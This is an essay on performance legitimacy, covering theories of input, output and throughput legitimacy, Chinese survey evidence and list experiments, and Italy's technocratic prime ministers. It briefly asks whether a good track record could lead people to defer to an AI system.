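# Performance legitimacy and whether AI could earn authority through demonstrated competence

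## What performance legitimacy means

Performance legitimacy is the acceptance that a ruler or an institution wins by delivering good results, such as rising incomes, safe streets or forecasts that come true. Political scientists contrast it with acceptance that comes from winning an election, following a lawful procedure or embodying a tradition. Much of the modern writing on it concerns China, whose government has presided over decades of fast growth without competitive national elections. A parallel literature on the European Union uses the term "output legitimacy".

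The idea also bears on artificial intelligence. An AI system has no voters or tradition behind it, but it can have a record of advice that worked, applications handled correctly, and predictions that held up. If the record stays good for long enough, people may stop checking the advice before they act on it, and at some point following advice turns into obeying. How far a good record can take an AI, or anyone else, from giving advice to being obeyed depends on distinctions between several terms that people often use interchangeably.

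### Authority, deference and legitimacy

Authority is the standing that leads others to follow one's decisions because of their source, without judging each one afresh. When a football referee gives a free kick, defenders who saw no foul still retreat ten yards because she gave it. A defender who retreated because a replay had convinced him there was a foul would be following the evidence instead.

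Deference is adopting another's judgement in place of one's own on a given question. It can occur without authority. A driver who thinks a grinding noise comes from the exhaust may defer to a mechanic who tells her it is a wheel bearing, but the mechanic cannot order her to have it repaired. Authority can also occur without deference, as when players obey a referee whose calls they think are wrong.

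Legitimacy has two senses. In the descriptive sense, it is people's belief that someone has the right to decide for them. If a man in a high-visibility jacket charges drivers ten pounds to park in a field next to a music festival, and they pay because they assume he is entitled to charge, he has descriptive legitimacy even if he has nothing to do with the field. In the normative sense, legitimacy is actually having the right, whatever people believe. A properly appointed traffic warden has it when she tickets a driver who thinks all parking fines are a scam.

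Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, contrasts normative theories, which set criteria a political system would have to meet, with empirical ones, which use polls, votes and public argument to see how far people consider it legitimate. Writers do not always say which sense they mean. Elizabeth Perry, in *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate?*, asks whether a regime has a "right to rule" in the eyes of its people, which is an empirical question. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, asks a normative one, about which arguments can establish a moral duty to obey collective decisions even when they go against one's own preferences. A survey could settle Perry's question, at least in a country where people answer surveys freely, but not Scharpf's.

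### Results, participation and process

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, based his main distinction, between input and output legitimacy, on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of the people, by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from government by the people. Binding decisions should express what citizens want, and citizens can be expected to comply because the laws are in some sense their own. Output legitimacy comes from government for the people. Decisions should serve the common interest, and it makes sense for citizens to obey because a government can deal with problems they cannot solve alone, through markets or through voluntary cooperation.

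Scharpf doubts that input legitimacy is enough on its own. Requiring everyone's consent justifies decisions very well, since people can hardly complain about what they agreed to, but the search for agreement may block any effective solution. Majority rule is quicker, but the outvoted minority must trust that the majority cares about the minority's welfare, and it has no reason to trust a hostile majority.

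In Scharpf's account, output legitimacy has two requirements, and the popular notion of "performance" tends to keep only the first. A government must solve problems effectively, and it must stay within limits that prevent it from using its powers against minorities or for the benefit of office holders. This is why Scharpf counts constitutional rights, independent courts and accountability to the electorate on the output side. A government that raised average incomes by expropriating an unpopular minority would fail the second requirement. In a later paper, *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014), Scharpf calls output-oriented legitimacy "primordial" in normative theory because coercive power may fall to "oppressive, predatory, vindictive or simply incompetent governors". A record of accurate decisions is direct evidence against incompetence but much weaker evidence against the other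 three faults.

Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, added another category, throughput legitimacy, for what happens between citizens' demands and the eventual policy. It refers to the quality of the governing process, which she judges by its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. Efficacy here means that the process is run competently, while effectiveness means that the policy works, so a slow, badly administered policy can still be effective.

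The three kinds of legitimacy do not compensate for one another equally. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, report the common assumption that good results can offset a lack of participation, and that bad results matter little if citizens approved the policy. Good process cannot make up for a policy that fails or one that nobody had a say in, but bad process can undermine the other two kinds of legitimacy. Schmidt's example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal overshadowed the Commission's achievements, including its work on enlarging the Union, and gave opponents an argument that the Union lacked democracy.

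If good results can make up for missing participation, they are the most promising route to authority for an AI system, which represents nobody. Schmidt, however, is writing about the legitimacy of a governing body's activities, and she assumes that the EU has already acquired legitimacy as an authority in one policy area after another. Her scheme can be used to evaluate a body that already governs, but it does not explain how a newcomer with good results and no office would come to govern.

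### Zhao's three sources, and the gap in Weber

The sociologist Dingxin Zhao comes closer to that question because he asks what a state's power can rest on. Zhao (2017) gives three answers in the Chinese-language book *Politics of Legitimacy*, each an ideal type that real states mix. Ideological legitimacy rests on values that the state upholds. Procedural legitimacy rests on recognised political processes, such as regular competitive elections. Performance legitimacy rests on the state's capacity to provide public goods, which benefit everyone at once, like order or clean water. Zhao's 2026 English-language book of the same title keeps these three sources and applies them beyond China, for instance to the current rise of conservatism and religious nationalism.

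Zhao says each source of legitimacy affects people's expectations of the state differently. When people share the state's ideology, the state can do a great deal, including lead the country in a wrong direction with everyone's support. When they care chiefly about procedure, politics is orderly, but they accept even a terrible decision as legitimate if it followed the proper steps. When they care about performance, they treat the state as a means to an end, and it has to keep delivering to a demanding public. The Politic's *Performance Legitimacy* quotes Zhao calling this last kind "intrinsically unstable because it carries concrete promises".

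Zhao was filling a gap in the typology of the German sociologist Max Weber, which is still the starting point for the subject. Weber named three grounds on which people accept rule. Under traditional authority they obey because it is customary; Perry gives imperial China as Weber's own example. Under charismatic authority they obey out of devotion to a leader, as many scholars say the Chinese did under Mao. Under rational-legal authority they obey impersonal laws and administrative procedures, as in modern democracies. In *The Idea of Competition in Dingxin Zhao’s The Confucian-Legalist State*, a review of an earlier book by Zhao, Hearn (2018) points out that Zhao's procedural and ideological types recombine Weber's three, while the performance type, which rests on good results, is missing from Weber.

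Weber did write that a charismatic leader who keeps failing his followers is likely to lose them. But in his account, the leader's victories are proof of an extraordinary gift, and people follow him for that gift. For Zhao, people submit because they can see what they gain by it.

Hearn adds that, in Zhao's view, only the state can claim this kind of legitimacy, because it is the ultimate coordinator of social order. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the concept to anything other than a state. A forecasting system or a chatbot coordinates nothing on its own. It supplies answers to the people and offices that do the coordinating, and they may take credit for the results or shift the blame.

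### Perry's objection, and a reply

Perry doubts that performance legitimacy is legitimacy at all. She argues that people can approve of their leaders and policies without granting those leaders a moral right to rule, so high approval in Chinese surveys does not settle whether the government is legitimate. She points out that Weber built his typology to explain why some regimes keep people's acceptance even when they perform badly. Acceptance that depends on good results presumably ends when they do, so it cannot explain this and counts only as support.

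This dispute is partly about terminology. Zhao already says that people under a performance-based state behave instrumentally, rather as customers do, and calling their attitude "support" would change little in his theory. The rest of the dispute is about what happens in a long slump. A government that survives only on its results should fall, but it may survive if its people also think it has a right to rule. Perry thinks outsiders cannot know in advance which kind of government China has, since people there cannot speak freely, and she writes that the only definitive proof that a regime has lost its legitimacy is its demise.

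The American political scientist David Easton, on whose work Scharpf and Schmidt both built, separated specific support from diffuse support. Specific support is approval that people tie to what they are currently getting, while diffuse support is an attachment to the institution itself that outlasts bad results. Someone who praises the health service because her operation went well last month is giving specific support, while someone who defends it while waiting eight months for an operation is giving diffuse support. Legitimacy in Perry's sense is much closer to diffuse support, with a moral claim added.

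The reply to Perry is that specific support may turn into diffuse support over time. Easton himself traced diffuse support partly to upbringing and partly to experience. After many good decisions, people stop checking each one and start trusting the source, and they put a bad decision down to bad luck. They then follow decisions because of where they come from, which is what authority means. They may also come to feel that the source ought to decide, though nothing guarantees this.

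This reply seems plausible, but it cannot be confirmed while results stay favourable, because people who support a government only for its results and people who are loyal to it give pollsters the same answers. Only a run of failures distinguishes them. Diffuse support can also fade. Perry allows that the Chinese Communist Party may hold a reservoir of legitimacy from its revolutionary years, but adds that "even the deepest reservoir will eventually evaporate unless regularly replenished".

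### Being asked, being believed, being in charge

"Earning authority through competence" can mean at least three things, and people arguing about AI often start with the weakest meaning and end with the strongest. Suppose the fruit growers in a valley have a neighbour who has correctly predicted the spring frosts for ten years.

The growers may consult her. They telephone in the evening, listen, check their own thermometers and decide for themselves. She only has to be right often enough to be worth calling, and if she is wrong one night, she loses nothing except perhaps the next call.

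Fruit growers may defer to a forecaster about frost. When she says it will freeze, they light the heaters without looking at a thermometer. To earn this deference, she needs a track record of forecasts on the same kind of question that somebody has scored against the results. Ten years of scored frost forecasts are no evidence of how well she predicts hail or the price of pears. Each grower can still decide to let his blossom freeze because fuel is expensive this year.

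The growers may instead accept her as the one who decides. She then orders the heaters lit on every farm and bills every grower, including the one who would rather lose his blossom. Her record does not justify this order, because the order depends on a judgement about whose crop is worth whose money, which nobody can check against a thermometer in the morning. According to Hearn, Zhao similarly observes that war and trade usually produce clear winners and losers, whereas in contests between ideologies the criteria for winning are themselves in dispute. She would need a reason for the unwilling grower to comply, which is the kind of reason Scharpf was looking for. Two philosophers of authority, Joseph Raz and David Estlund, disagree about whether a better record could ever supply one.

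In practice the growers may end up there without choosing to. If everyone lights their heaters when she says to, people stop buying thermometers, and after some years nobody is able to contradict her. She then decides what happens in the valley on cold nights, though nobody gave her the right to. An outsider who saw the growers obey her might mistake their obedience for legitimacy.

### Five questions for any case

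The distinctions above reduce to five questions, which apply equally to a government, a central bank or a piece of software.

1. What results did anyone claim? The claim may concern a policy that works or merely an office that runs faster, which is Schmidt's difference between effectiveness and efficacy. It also matters for whom the results were good. Scharpf mentions interest rates that the German central bank set for Germany and that could put people out of work in France.

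2. Who measured them? A ruler or a vendor who keeps the score has an obvious interest in it. Even honest scorers may struggle, since policy results can stay uncertain for some time and open to interpretation.

3. What authority did people grant? They may have agreed only to consult, to defer on one kind of question, or to let someone else decide. It is worth checking the practice as well as the rule, because an official who signs whatever the adviser recommends has handed over more than the paperwork shows.

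4. Who could withdraw it? Schmidt and Wood describe accountability as a sequence in which an actor gives information about its conduct, others discuss it, and they can then reward or punish. If nobody can take the last step, the first two amount to publicity. The people who can withdraw the authority are often not the people who live with the decisions.

5. What did a failure do? Approval may have dropped with the results, as Zhao would expect, or people may have forgiven the error, as they do when support has become diffuse. Sometimes they go on complying simply because they have no alternative left, and from the outside this can look just like forgiveness.

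## China: support for a government that points to its results

After 1978 the Chinese Communist Party dismantled collective farming and opened the country to markets, giving up much of the ideology that had justified its rule. It had no competitive national elections to justify its rule instead, so it pointed to economic growth. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) puts GDP per head at about 60 times its level when the reforms began and estimates that more than 800 million people have left poverty.

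The usual claim is that people accept one-party rule because their lives have improved under it, through rising incomes and, since the early 2000s, health insurance, pensions and better roads. This is plausible, but a theory of legitimacy also requires that people would accept the Party's rule less if the improvements stopped. Surveys taken in good years provide evidence mostly about the first claim.

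### From the Mandate of Heaven to growth

Zhao, who counts performance among his three sources of legitimacy, thinks Chinese rulers justified themselves by results long before the Communists did. He discusses the present government together with the doctrine of the Mandate of Heaven. In *The Mandate of Heaven*, Roy (2022) traces the doctrine to the eleventh century BC, when the Zhou dynasty overthrew the Shang and had to justify taking the throne. The Zhou claimed that Heaven, a divine force, approves only one ruler at a time, and that its approval had passed from the Shang to them.

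The argument also applied to the Zhou, because if Heaven could abandon one dynasty for ruling badly, it could abandon the next. People judged whether a ruler still had Heaven's support by things they could see, such as harvests, floods, public order and the fate of rebellions. A ruler who wanted to keep the Mandate had good reason to maintain dykes and granaries. Zhao's account of the state since 1978 is similar, with the public in place of Heaven and GDP in place of dykes.

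The parallel is only partial, though. Under the Zhou, a good harvest was a sign that the ruler had a right to rule, whereas growth today is, by Zhao's own account, something people expect in return for accepting the government's rule. Perry's objection that approval is different from a moral right to rule therefore applies more strongly to the modern version than to the ancient one. The ancient doctrine was also easy to apply in hindsight, since any dynasty that fell could be said to have lost the Mandate.

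Relying on results for legitimacy may also help a government achieve them. According to *Performance Legitimacy, State Autonomy and China's Economic Miracle*, the Chinese state has to change course quickly when a policy backfires because its legitimacy rests mainly on performance, and it can do so because it inherited a high degree of autonomy. The paper attributes China's growth to this readiness to abandon failing policies and argues that there is no fixed "Chinese model" for other countries to copy.

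Zhao still considers this kind of legitimacy fragile. Anyone can see each year whether the government met its growth target, whereas the promise of a classless society has no deadline. The Politic quotes his prediction that unfulfilled promises will "trigger immediate political crisis".

Economic success can also cause trouble for a government, because it changes what people want. Eaton and Hasmath (2020) argue in *Economic Legitimation in a New Era* that people in poor societies tend to accept heavy state intervention in the economy, but care more about fairness and personal freedom as they grow richer. In late 2015 and early 2016, they surveyed 1,025 residents of six Chinese cities by telephone. They found that 58% agreed that state-owned firms must control the sectors that matter most for security and livelihoods, but only 38% thought state-owned firms were well run, and 69% saw corruption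 as a major problem in them. The youngest respondents were the least supportive of state control and the most critical of how managers ran the firms.

Chinese academics have had similar doubts. Eaton and Hasmath cite two reviews of Chinese articles on legitimacy. In articles from 2002 to 2007, half the authors named growth as a crucial part of the state's strategy. In articles from 2008 to 2012, 21% saw growth as the key to keeping the right to rule, and there was a near consensus that the state should look for other sources of legitimacy.

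### What the Ash Center surveys measured

Cunningham and his co-authors use the longest-running independent record of what Chinese citizens tell pollsters about their government. Harvard's Ash Center designed the survey, and a Chinese polling firm carried it out in eight waves between 2003 and 2016. In face-to-face interviews, more than 31,000 people in cities and villages rated four levels of government from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 4 (very satisfied). The table gives the percentage who chose 3 or 4.

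| Level of government | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 86.1 | 95.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Provincial | 75.0 | 89.2 | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| County | 52.0 | 74.8 | 62.8 | 73.9 |
| Township | 43.6 | 61.5 | 54.8 | 70.2 |

Satisfaction with the central government was high from the start and had little room to rise. Most of the gain was in satisfaction with local government, whose officials people meet in person. In 2003 more respondents were dissatisfied with their township government than satisfied with it, so people were willing to criticize at least some part of government to an interviewer. Roughly 15% of each sample had dealt with local officials in the past year. Among them, the share who said that officials had completely resolved their problem rose from 19% in 2004 to 56% in 2016.

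The best evidence that these attitudes follow material change is that the people who got more from the government became more satisfied with it, and they credited the level of government that provided the benefits. In 2003 the leaders Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao began to build a basic safety net for people who had gained little from economic growth, and the surveys happened to begin that summer. Between 2005 and 2011 the share of villagers with basic medical insurance rose from 32% to 83%. Over the whole survey period, satisfaction with township government rose by 0.76 points among poorer rural residents and 0.42 among richer ones. It rose by 0.78 in the rural interior and 0.19 in rural areas near the coast. Most of these differences disappeared when Cunningham and colleagues controlled for local social spending, roads and the income gap between town and country.

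They also examined air quality, a result that newspapers could not easily embellish. In June 2016 they matched each respondent's opinion of the local air with the pollution that instruments recorded in that city on the same day, and found that the two were correlated. For each point lower that respondents rated the air on a ten-point scale, they rated the government's environmental work 0.08 points lower on the four-point scale. Someone who rated the air 3 would therefore rate that work 0.4 points lower on average than a neighbour who rated the air 8, a modest but noticeable difference.

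These findings are correlations. A county with a generous health budget may also have more honest officials or better schools, and its residents may be responding to those. A stronger test than the Ash Center's comparisons would measure trust in government in two similar towns, before and after one of them lost its main factory because foreign orders fell.

Some opinions also seem to have changed too quickly for rising living standards to explain. Between January 2015 and March 2016, satisfaction with township government rose by 15 points, and the share of people who considered local officials clean went from 44% to 65%. Cunningham and colleagues favour Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign, which had led to the arrest of more than 120 senior figures and over 100,000 lower officials, as the explanation for the change in views on corruption. This is reasonable, although the campaign had been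 under way since 2013 and much of the jump came late. Differences between the samples may also have contributed, and respondents may have become more cautious about what they told interviewers.

Trust depends on more than results. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, cites research by Manion finding that village elections raised trust in the lowest level of government, but essentially only where villagers had a meaningful choice of candidates.

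### How a list experiment works

Truex asks readers to imagine a stranger knocking on their door, asking whether they trust the Communist Party, and writing down the answer. Some people may fear consequences, while others may treat the survey as an exam and look for the standard answer, as Chinese pupils learn to do in lessons on Party ideology. Truex and a co-author estimate that about 10% of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes to the regime in a survey.

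A list experiment lets people answer without revealing their individual opinions, even to the researchers. To estimate support for a leader, for example, researchers might split 2,000 people at random into two groups of 1,000. One group reads three harmless statements, such as "I like spicy food", "I prefer trains to planes" and "I consider myself a sports fan", and each person reports only how many they agree with. The other group does the same with a list that adds "I support the leader". If the average count is 1.6 in the first group and 2.3 in the second, the extra 0.7 must come from the added statement, so about 70% support the leader.

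The method has several known flaws. A person who agrees with all four statements reveals her answer to the sensitive one, so designers choose harmless items that few people would all agree with. Items that an official could verify, such as attending a match every week, protect people less than items about taste. In face-to-face surveys, interviewers have seen respondents count the statements on their fingers. The estimate is also noisy because it is the difference between two averages. If individual counts in the example have a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error is about 8 points, compared with about 2 points for a direct question put to all 2,000 people.

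Carelessness is harder to deal with because it can look like hidden opposition. Suppose 90% of people really support the leader, but one respondent in five types a number without reading and would have typed the same number for either list. These careless respondents add nothing to the difference between the groups, so the experiment estimates support at 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. A researcher could easily conclude that 18% of the population had been lying.

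### How much of the support is real

Truex reports a study by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, who ran two online surveys of about 2,000 people each in 2020. Well over 90% of respondents supported Xi Jinping when asked directly, compared with 65 to 70% in the list version. About 65% agreed that the government works for the people, and just over 50% agreed that China's system of government is best, giving an overall range of 50 to 70%. Asked directly, only 8% of those unwilling to protest gave fear as the reason, but in the list version nearly 40% of all respondents did.

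Carter, Carter and Schick call their figures an upper bound, since people who worry about online surveillance may stay cautious even in a list experiment. Careless answering would bias the figures downward. They dropped the fastest and slowest tenth of respondents and report much the same results after removing inattentive respondents, which reduces this concern. Still, Truex notes that online panels in China include professional survey takers who rush, and sometimes bots.

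*Making the List* (2022) found a smaller gap. Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 people online in 2018 and asked how many items they trusted on a list of neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, the police and, for two of the three groups, a level of government. Trust in the central government was 90.4% when people were asked directly and 76.7% in the list experiment. For local government the figures were 72.3% and 67%, and the margin of error on the 67% extends below 50%. The central government's lead over local government shrinks from 18 points to about 10 when people can answer privately.

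They also asked about the removal of the limit on presidential terms in March 2018. Among people who took a side when asked directly, 59.6% said they supported it. The list estimate was 22.6 points lower, at about 37%, but the measure is so noisy that they claim only to have found no evidence of a majority in favour. Respondents seem to have separated their general trust in the centre from their view of this recent decision, which makes the figure for general trust more believable.

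Fear is probably the main reason people exaggerate their trust, but Nicholson and Huang found another. People who habitually adjust their behaviour to make a good impression overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, but showed no such pattern for local government. They may praise the central government out of politeness. People with high incomes also overstated their trust, while people with low incomes did not.

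Wenfang Tang ran the only list experiment on political trust with a nationally representative sample, as part of a face-to-face survey in 2012–13. It estimated trust in the central government at only 4 points below the level people reported when asked directly. Carter, Carter and Schick attribute the small gap to verifiable items and weak anonymity, but people may also have had less to hide in 2012. Nicholson and Huang think the question has become more sensitive since then, which affects how to interpret the Ash Center's figures. If people exaggerated their trust by a constant amount, every wave would be equally inflated and the upward trend would remain, but if exaggeration grew under Xi, part of the late rise would be spurious.

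Together, the studies suggest that most Chinese citizens support their central government, though the share is well below the 90% or more who say they do when asked directly. Truex reaches much the same view.

### When effort stops paying

The sociologist Martin Whyte asked people a less dangerous question, why some are rich and others poor. In the 1990s and 2000s, many observers expected China's growing inequality to cause mass unrest, which they called a "social volcano". Whyte and his colleagues ran national in-person surveys in 2004, 2009 and 2014, each with about 2,500 to 3,300 respondents, and found that most people thought poverty came from lack of ability, effort or education. They accepted unequal outcomes because they believed that people had a reasonably fair chance to get ahead.

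In 2023 Whyte, Scott Rozelle and Michael Alisky repeated the questions. Mazzocco and Kennedy report in *Is It Me or the Economic System?* that agreement with the statement "In our country, effort is always rewarded" had fallen from 62% to 28%. The share of respondents who called lack of effort an important cause of poverty fell from well over 60% in 2014 to 33% in 2023. Unequal opportunity rose from fifth to first in the list of causes, and an unfair economic structure rose from ninth to third. In every income bracket, more people than before said their family's economic situation had got worse.

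The survey method changed between 2014 and 2023, which makes the results harder to compare. The three 2023 surveys ran online, through an app, with samples of roughly 7,500 to 13,000. People may be franker online than with an interviewer, and online samples in China tend to be younger, more urban and better educated. The researchers weighted for province, age, gender and education, but weighting cannot recover the views of people who never take online surveys. No wave used both methods, so researchers cannot separate the effect of the switch from real changes in opinion. Much of the 34-point fall is still probably real, because the answers about ability, effort and opportunity all moved in the same direction and families also reported worse finances.

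The series has a second gap, nine years long, in the middle. The slowdown, the property slump and the pandemic all fall within that gap, and the change may have come gradually or within months. Mazzocco and Kennedy suggest that people accept inequality more easily while the economy grows quickly. If so, growth mattered indirectly, by letting people believe the system was fair.

Blaming the economic system is also different from blaming the Party. *Getting Ahead in Today's China*, the academic study of these surveys, predicts that people will grow more sceptical as leaders try to mobilise them, but sees no imminent threat to political stability.

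More recent polling is more positive. *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy*, by Dong, Kafura and colleagues, reports a telephone survey of 1,002 adults between April and June 2025. It found that 84% called the country's economic conditions good and 61% thought they had improved over the past year. This may reflect some recovery after 2023, but the questions also differ. Whyte asked whether the rules were fair, while the 2025 survey asked how the country was doing, in live interviews over state-owned phone networks. The same person could sincerely say that the economy is good and that effort is not rewarded.

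### Zero-COVID as a test

The government's handling of the pandemic is the closest it has come to breaking a promise in recent years. For almost three years it kept infections very low with lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine, and presented the result as proof that its system protected people better than Western ones. By late 2022 the measures could no longer contain the virus without unbearable hardship. Crowds protested in several cities in November, the government abandoned most of the controls in December, and the virus spread through most of the population within weeks.

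According to Zhao's theory, this should have caused an immediate political crisis. A short crisis did occur, and it ended when the government reversed its policy, as one would expect if a state whose authority depends on results has to change course quickly. But the reversal was itself a conspicuous failure, and no challenge to the Party's rule followed it.

Visible effort may have stood in for results during the last stretch of zero-COVID. The Diplomat (2022) described the policy using "performative governance", a term the political scientist Iza Ding developed for officials who cannot solve a problem the public cares about deeply and so make a show of working on it. Chinese officials have strong incentives to do this. Protests can ruin a career, and superiors in Hubei province punished one official for an ill-tempered reply to an online complaint. In 2022, a local official who could not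 stop a highly infectious variant could still show effort by being out on the street at midnight in protective clothing.

Whyte's 2023 surveys came soon after zero-COVID, and Mazzocco and Kennedy think the strictness of 2022 shaped the answers. But the previous wave was in 2014, so nobody can separate the effect of zero-COVID on trust from that of falling house prices.

### Why discontent has not brought the regime down

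Fear seems to be part of the answer, since 40% of people in the list experiment said it kept them from protesting. Mazzocco and Kennedy expect discontented people to respond in quieter ways, such as doing the minimum at work, avoiding attention or leaving the country. In 2023 American officials stopped ten times as many Chinese migrants at the US southern border as in 2022. An approval survey would not count any of this as a loss of legitimacy, and a government that looked only at whether people protest would miss it too.

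Critics of the system also disagree about whether they want multi-party democracy. Truex describes a study by Jee and Zhang in which about 42% of respondents opposed the present authoritarian system, and about half of those also rejected multi-party democracy. Many who rejected both owe their status to the party-state and doubt they would keep it under another system.

People tend to blame local officials for problems. The centre presents itself as virtuous and its policies as sound until corrupt subordinates distort them. Local governments provide the services, carry out unpopular national policies and do most of the repressing, so most protests are against them. When the centre punishes a corrupt county chief, it gets credit for correcting a fault in its own system. This strategy depends on people seeing the central and local governments as separate, and Truex mentions emerging evidence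 that the gap between trust in the two may be exaggerated and is possibly narrowing.

Nationalism gives people a reason to support the Party that does not depend on this year's income. In a very large online sample that Truex cites, younger respondents were more nationalistic than older ones, so the generation most critical of state-owned firms may also be the most open to this appeal. But a government that asks people to judge it by national strength can disappoint them there too, and Zhao considers mass nationalism in China to have been weak since Mao. According to Foreign Affairs (2023), the Party has also turned to law to justify its rule, after official growth fell to 3% in 2022 and the economy became a political liability.

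The Party's leaders may believe in performance legitimacy more firmly than the evidence warrants. An opinion article from CIS, an Australian think tank, argues that they have used growth to justify the dictatorship for so long that they do not think they could keep power without it. If so, they have a strong reason to control the economic data the public sees. In 2023 youth unemployment rose so quickly that the statistics bureau stopped publishing the figure, and it later introduced one that excluded students. According to Foreign Affairs, growth in 2022 was probably below the official 3%.

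Control of this kind works better on national totals than on daily life. People can see smog from their windows, and graduates know when they are out of work. But an unemployed graduate cannot see whether a million others are in the same position, so he may blame bad luck or a poor choice of degree. In the 2025 telephone survey, 44% of respondents said they could afford only necessities or struggled to buy even those, while 84% said the national economy was in good shape.

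The government can also use surveys to promote its record. The large academic surveys needed the government's cooperation, and Carter, Carter and Schick point out that Party propaganda routinely cites the Ash Center's satisfaction figures.

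## Expert governments and central banks

Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out, so outsiders can hardly tell whether public support for it would survive bad results. This is easier to see when democracies give power to experts, because elected politicians can take it back. Italy has let experts run whole governments, and most rich democracies have given control of interest rates to a central bank.

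### Two appointments in Italy

Italy can have a prime minister who has never stood for election. The president appoints the prime minister, who then needs a vote of confidence from both chambers of parliament. The political scientists Giannone and Cozzolino count four technocratic prime ministers (ones chosen for their expertise) since 1993, most recently Mario Monti and Mario Draghi.

Monti came to office in a borrowing crisis. By November 2011 investors wanted over five percentage points more interest on ten-year loans to Italy than to Germany. Silvio Berlusconi, who had started with a record majority, resigned as prime minister on 12 November, and President Giorgio Napolitano turned to Monti, an economist and former European commissioner. According to the New Statesman, Napolitano orchestrated Berlusconi's removal. *Super Mario 2* (Garzia and Karremans, 2021) compares Monti's government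 in detail with Mario Draghi's. All of Monti's ministers were unelected experts, and about 90% of each chamber voted for them. Their task was to cut the deficit and restore Italy's credibility with investors and EU institutions. Monti had wanted party politicians in his cabinet, but the parties preferred to support unpopular reforms from outside the government.

Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank (ECB), took over as Italy's prime minister in February 2021, after a coalition broke up during the pandemic. This time most parties were eager to join the government, and he won 535 votes in the Chamber of Deputies and 262 in the Senate. His cabinet had fifteen party politicians and eight experts, who ran key ministries such as finance and justice. He had to manage the pandemic and had more than €200 billion of European recovery money to spend.

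### Popular before they had done anything

Garzia and Karremans found that both men began with higher trust ratings than any other Italian prime minister since 1991. Blitz Quotidiano reported a poll from Monti's first weeks in which 84% of Italians viewed him favourably, including almost 60% of supporters of the Northern League, which had voted against him.

This early support cannot have rested on results in office, because there were none yet. People were judging the two men on their earlier careers, and probably also welcomed a change from their predecessors. Monti had made his name in Brussels policing mergers and cartels, which is weak evidence that he could reform pensions.

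Monti's results then began to arrive, and the painful ones came first. On 5 December 2011 he presented the "Save Italy" decree, which raised the retirement age and the tax on homes. According to Blitz Quotidiano, the polling firm Demopolis had measured trust in him at 65% on 22 November, and after the decree it was 54%. Another series, reported by Blitz Quotidiano (2012), shows a slower decline:

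| Date | Trust in Monti |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2011 | 50% |
| 1 December 2011 | 62% |
| February 2012 | 59% |
| 28 March 2012 | 55% |
| April 2012 | 51% |

Garzia and Karremans pooled the polls of seven firms and found that trust fell below 50% in March 2012 and mostly stayed there until Monti resigned. Emanuele (2012) analysed an April survey of 1,500 people and also found that the government had lost its majority approval. According to the title, *Il governo Monti perde appeal, piace solo la lotta all'evasione*, the only thing people still liked was the fight against tax evasion.

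Trust in Draghi moved differently from trust in Monti. In one monthly series, it was 65% in February 2021, 51% in April and 63% in July, then stayed between 51% and 58% until June 2022, when it was 53%. Garzia and Karremans had argued that Monti lost support because of austerity rather than because he was unelected, and had expected Draghi to have an easier time because he had money to hand out. Draghi's ratings are consistent with this explanation, but two governments in such different circumstances cannot prove it.

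### Parliament chose the moment

Neither man left office when the public turned against him. Monti governed for about nine months while less than half the country trusted him. He fell only when Berlusconi's party, the largest of those backing him, withdrew its support on 6 December 2012. Two days later he announced that he would resign once parliament had passed the budget.

Draghi's government fell in July 2022. The Five Star Movement accused him of neglecting the cost of living, and he offered his resignation, which President Sergio Mattarella refused. Five Star, the League and Berlusconi's party then withheld their confidence, and Draghi resigned for good on 21 July.

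Polls differed on how popular Draghi was. VelvetMag (2022) reported a Demos survey in which a large majority still thought well of him. In a Termometro Politico poll from the week of his resignation, reported by ItaliaChiamaItalia, 42.7% trusted him and 56.9% did not. Even in the less favourable poll, he was about as popular as Monti had been through most of 2012, when parliament kept Monti in office. An election was due by the following spring, so the parties had a reason to distance themselves from Draghi that had little to do with how well he governed.

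Monti also put his record to voters in the election of February 2013, when he led a centrist coalition even though, as a senator for life, he did not need a seat. The coalition won about 10.6% of the vote for the Chamber of Deputies, while Five Star, which had never been in government, won about a quarter.

Yet many Italians thought he had done what he was brought in to do. In a Demopolis poll that Blitz Quotidiano reported after his 13 months in office, two thirds valued his work to repair the public finances and save the country from default, and 61% credited him with restoring Italy's international credibility. But 80% disliked the level of taxation, and 57% thought he should have stayed out of the campaign and remained above the parties. Many people evidently accepted him as an emergency manager but did not want him as a party leader seeking his own mandate.

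It is also unclear how much Monti contributed to the rescue. The gap between Italian and German interest rates had roughly halved by the time he resigned, but much of the fall came after July 2012, when Draghi, then head of the ECB, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Some of the credit Italians gave Monti may therefore belong to the central bank.

Draghi never stood for election, and seven in ten people in the Termometro Politico poll said they would not vote for a list led by him. The winner in September 2022 was Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy, the main party that had opposed him throughout. The result was probably not simply a rejection of Draghi, as a commentator in Blitz Quotidiano took it to be, since Garzia and Karremans found that in February 2021 Meloni's supporters were, if anything, keener on his government than Five Star's.

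Technocratic governments may also affect how people feel about democracy itself. Merler (2019), in *Technocracy, Trust and Democracy*, used Monti's appointment as a natural experiment, treating it much like the treatment in a trial. She reasoned that satisfaction with democracy could fall because citizens lost a say, or rise because they expected better results, so the overall effect was uncertain in advance. Her results suggest that citizens' attitudes are more complex than the debate usually assumes.

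### Why governments gave up interest rates

Central banks hold their powers more securely than expert governments do. A central bank sets the interest rate on which commercial banks base their own rates. Higher rates discourage borrowing and spending, which slows inflation but also leads to job losses.

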